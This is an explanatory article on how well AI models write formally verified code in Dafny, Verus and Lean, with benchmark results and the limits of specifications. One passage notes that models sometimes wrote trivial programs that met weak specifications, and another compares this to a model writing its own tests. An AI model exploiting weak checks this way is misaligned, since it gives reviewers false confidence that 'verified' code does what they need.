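With both lines in place, every function that passes does sort, but it may still be useless. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would satisfy the specification, but it would be far too slow, because a list of just 20 different items has about 2.4 billion billion orders. The specification also doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first when the function sorts customers by surname, so somebody has to decide whether that matters.

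### How often models can write the proof

In 2025, models could often write verified code for small problems in Dafny but rarely in Lean. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and had them write both the code and the proof. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The solutions typically needed fewer than 100 lines.

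| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The last column is the benchmark's headline result, but it includes nine times as many attempts as a single model had. Some of the tasks also differed between languages, so the table doesn't rank the languages' difficulty exactly. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean came last because models had trained more on its use in mathematics than on proofs about programs.

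Models had improved quickly on an easier task. DafnyBench supplies a finished program and its specification, and the model only adds the hints that Dafny needs. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classes this task as local repair and contrasts it with benchmarks that require a whole verified program. Verina, a Lean benchmark, is one of these harder benchmarks. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that a better verification method raised the Verina score from 15% to 55% on a small budget. That score includes cases where the system proved a claim false.

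The largest recent change is on VeriContest, a set of about 1,000 programming contest problems in Rust. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one attempt per problem in spring 2026. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, but when given the code and its specification, it proved the code correct for only 13.8%. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 completed the proof for 20.5% with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair guided by error messages.

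By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had proved all of them. They translated the code and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 claims, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a valid proof of every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. In a second run, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried each claim first, and Opus took over the 179 it failed to prove. The recorded cost of that run was $643.

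The jump from 13.8% to 100% exaggerates how much the models improved, because Opus could run Lean freely and submit each proof up to 40 times. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave it 50 of the hardest problems in Verus, without those tools, it proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, though no Lean versions existed. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which verifies code for customers, so they have an interest in a good result. But a proof is unusually easy for outsiders to confirm, since anyone can run the checker.

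VeriContest also leaves out the problems that were hardest to prove. Its builders dropped any problem whose solution they couldn't verify within about 40 minutes, with experts helping in the second half of that time. They also excluded problems that need decimal arithmetic or complex data structures. A perfect score therefore shows that models can now prove small programs of a kind already known to be provable.

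### Who checks the specification?

The proofs on VeriContest started from specifications that experts had reviewed. When Xie and colleagues had models write the specifications from the problem descriptions, GPT-5.5 got 57.2% right and no other model got more than 27.2%. When GPT-5.5 had to write the specification, code and proof itself, it got all three right for only 6.8% of the problems. Serbanuta and colleagues didn't repeat the specification task with newer models, so their success with proofs doesn't show progress on specifications.

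A proof can't expose a misunderstanding in the specification. If a model believes that every fourth year is a leap year, it can write

```
ensures result == (year % 4 == 0)
```

and then prove that the careless `isLeapYear` satisfies it. The checker will accept the proof, and the function will be wrong about 1900. This is the same circularity as when a model writes the tests for its own code, except that the word "verified" now makes the result look more trustworthy.

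Experts make mistakes with specifications too. One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The draft specification did not require each answer to be either −1 or a valid position, so it accepted −9 and −8. The program was correct and had a valid proof, but a wrong program could have met the same specification. Xie and colleagues found 60 specifications with such gaps in a benchmark whose construction included expert review.

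The researchers found the gaps in the specifications by testing. For each problem, they collected inputs with deliberately wrong outputs, about 2,600 for the typical problem, and ran the specification to see whether it rejected them. This is mutation testing applied to a specification instead of a test suite, and it has the same limit, since it detects only the gaps that one of the wrong outputs exposes. They also couldn't run specifications that make claims about infinitely many values, so people had to check those by hand.

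Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions in their benchmark and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak. Another 15% were poor translations from other languages. Models sometimes wrote a trivial program when a weak specification allowed it. It would be hard to call this cheating, since the programs met the specification.

Reading the specification instead of the code may not save a reviewer much time. The typical VeriContest problem has 33 lines of code and 26 lines of specification. For the function that reverses digits, the specification is itself a small program that reverses digits, in a form that is easier to reason about. It returns 0 when the reversed number is too large to store, and only someone who knows the function's purpose can say whether it should return 0 or report an error.

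Specifications save more reading when the requirement is short and the code is long. The two-line specification for sorting is the same for a simple ten-line loop and a highly tuned thousand-line routine. A model can rewrite that routine every week to make it faster, and nobody has to reread it to know that it still sorts.

### What people have verified so far

People have verified some substantial software. Xie and colleagues cite two examples from 2009. Klein and colleagues verified an operating system kernel called seL4, and Leroy verified a compiler. A great deal of other software depends on these programs, so a fault in either can do widespread damage. Their requirements also change less than those of a typical website.

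Such projects are rare because, according to Bursuc and colleagues, verifying software takes much more human work than programming it. Even in VeriContest, the typical solution needed 94 lines of proof for its 33 lines of code, and the longest proof ran to 1,769 lines.

Models are now reducing that part of the cost. The Opus run on VeriContest cost about five cents per line of code. That rate would be misleading for a large system, because the contest problems are small and separate, whereas a proof about one part of a large system often depends on what other parts guarantee. Asymptotic has used its tool since June 2026 on software for the Solana blockchain, where it has to write the specifications from scratch. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their benchmark results carry over to that work.

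Most of the patches in this field's benchmarks would be even harder to specify. To prove a repair to `kernS` correct, someone would first have to define which strings count as mathematical expressions and what each one means, and the library has never had such a definition. The developers' one-line test needed only one example. A proof would also not address many of the objections that maintainers raised in METR's study, because a verbose patch that ignores the project's conventions can still satisfy its specification.
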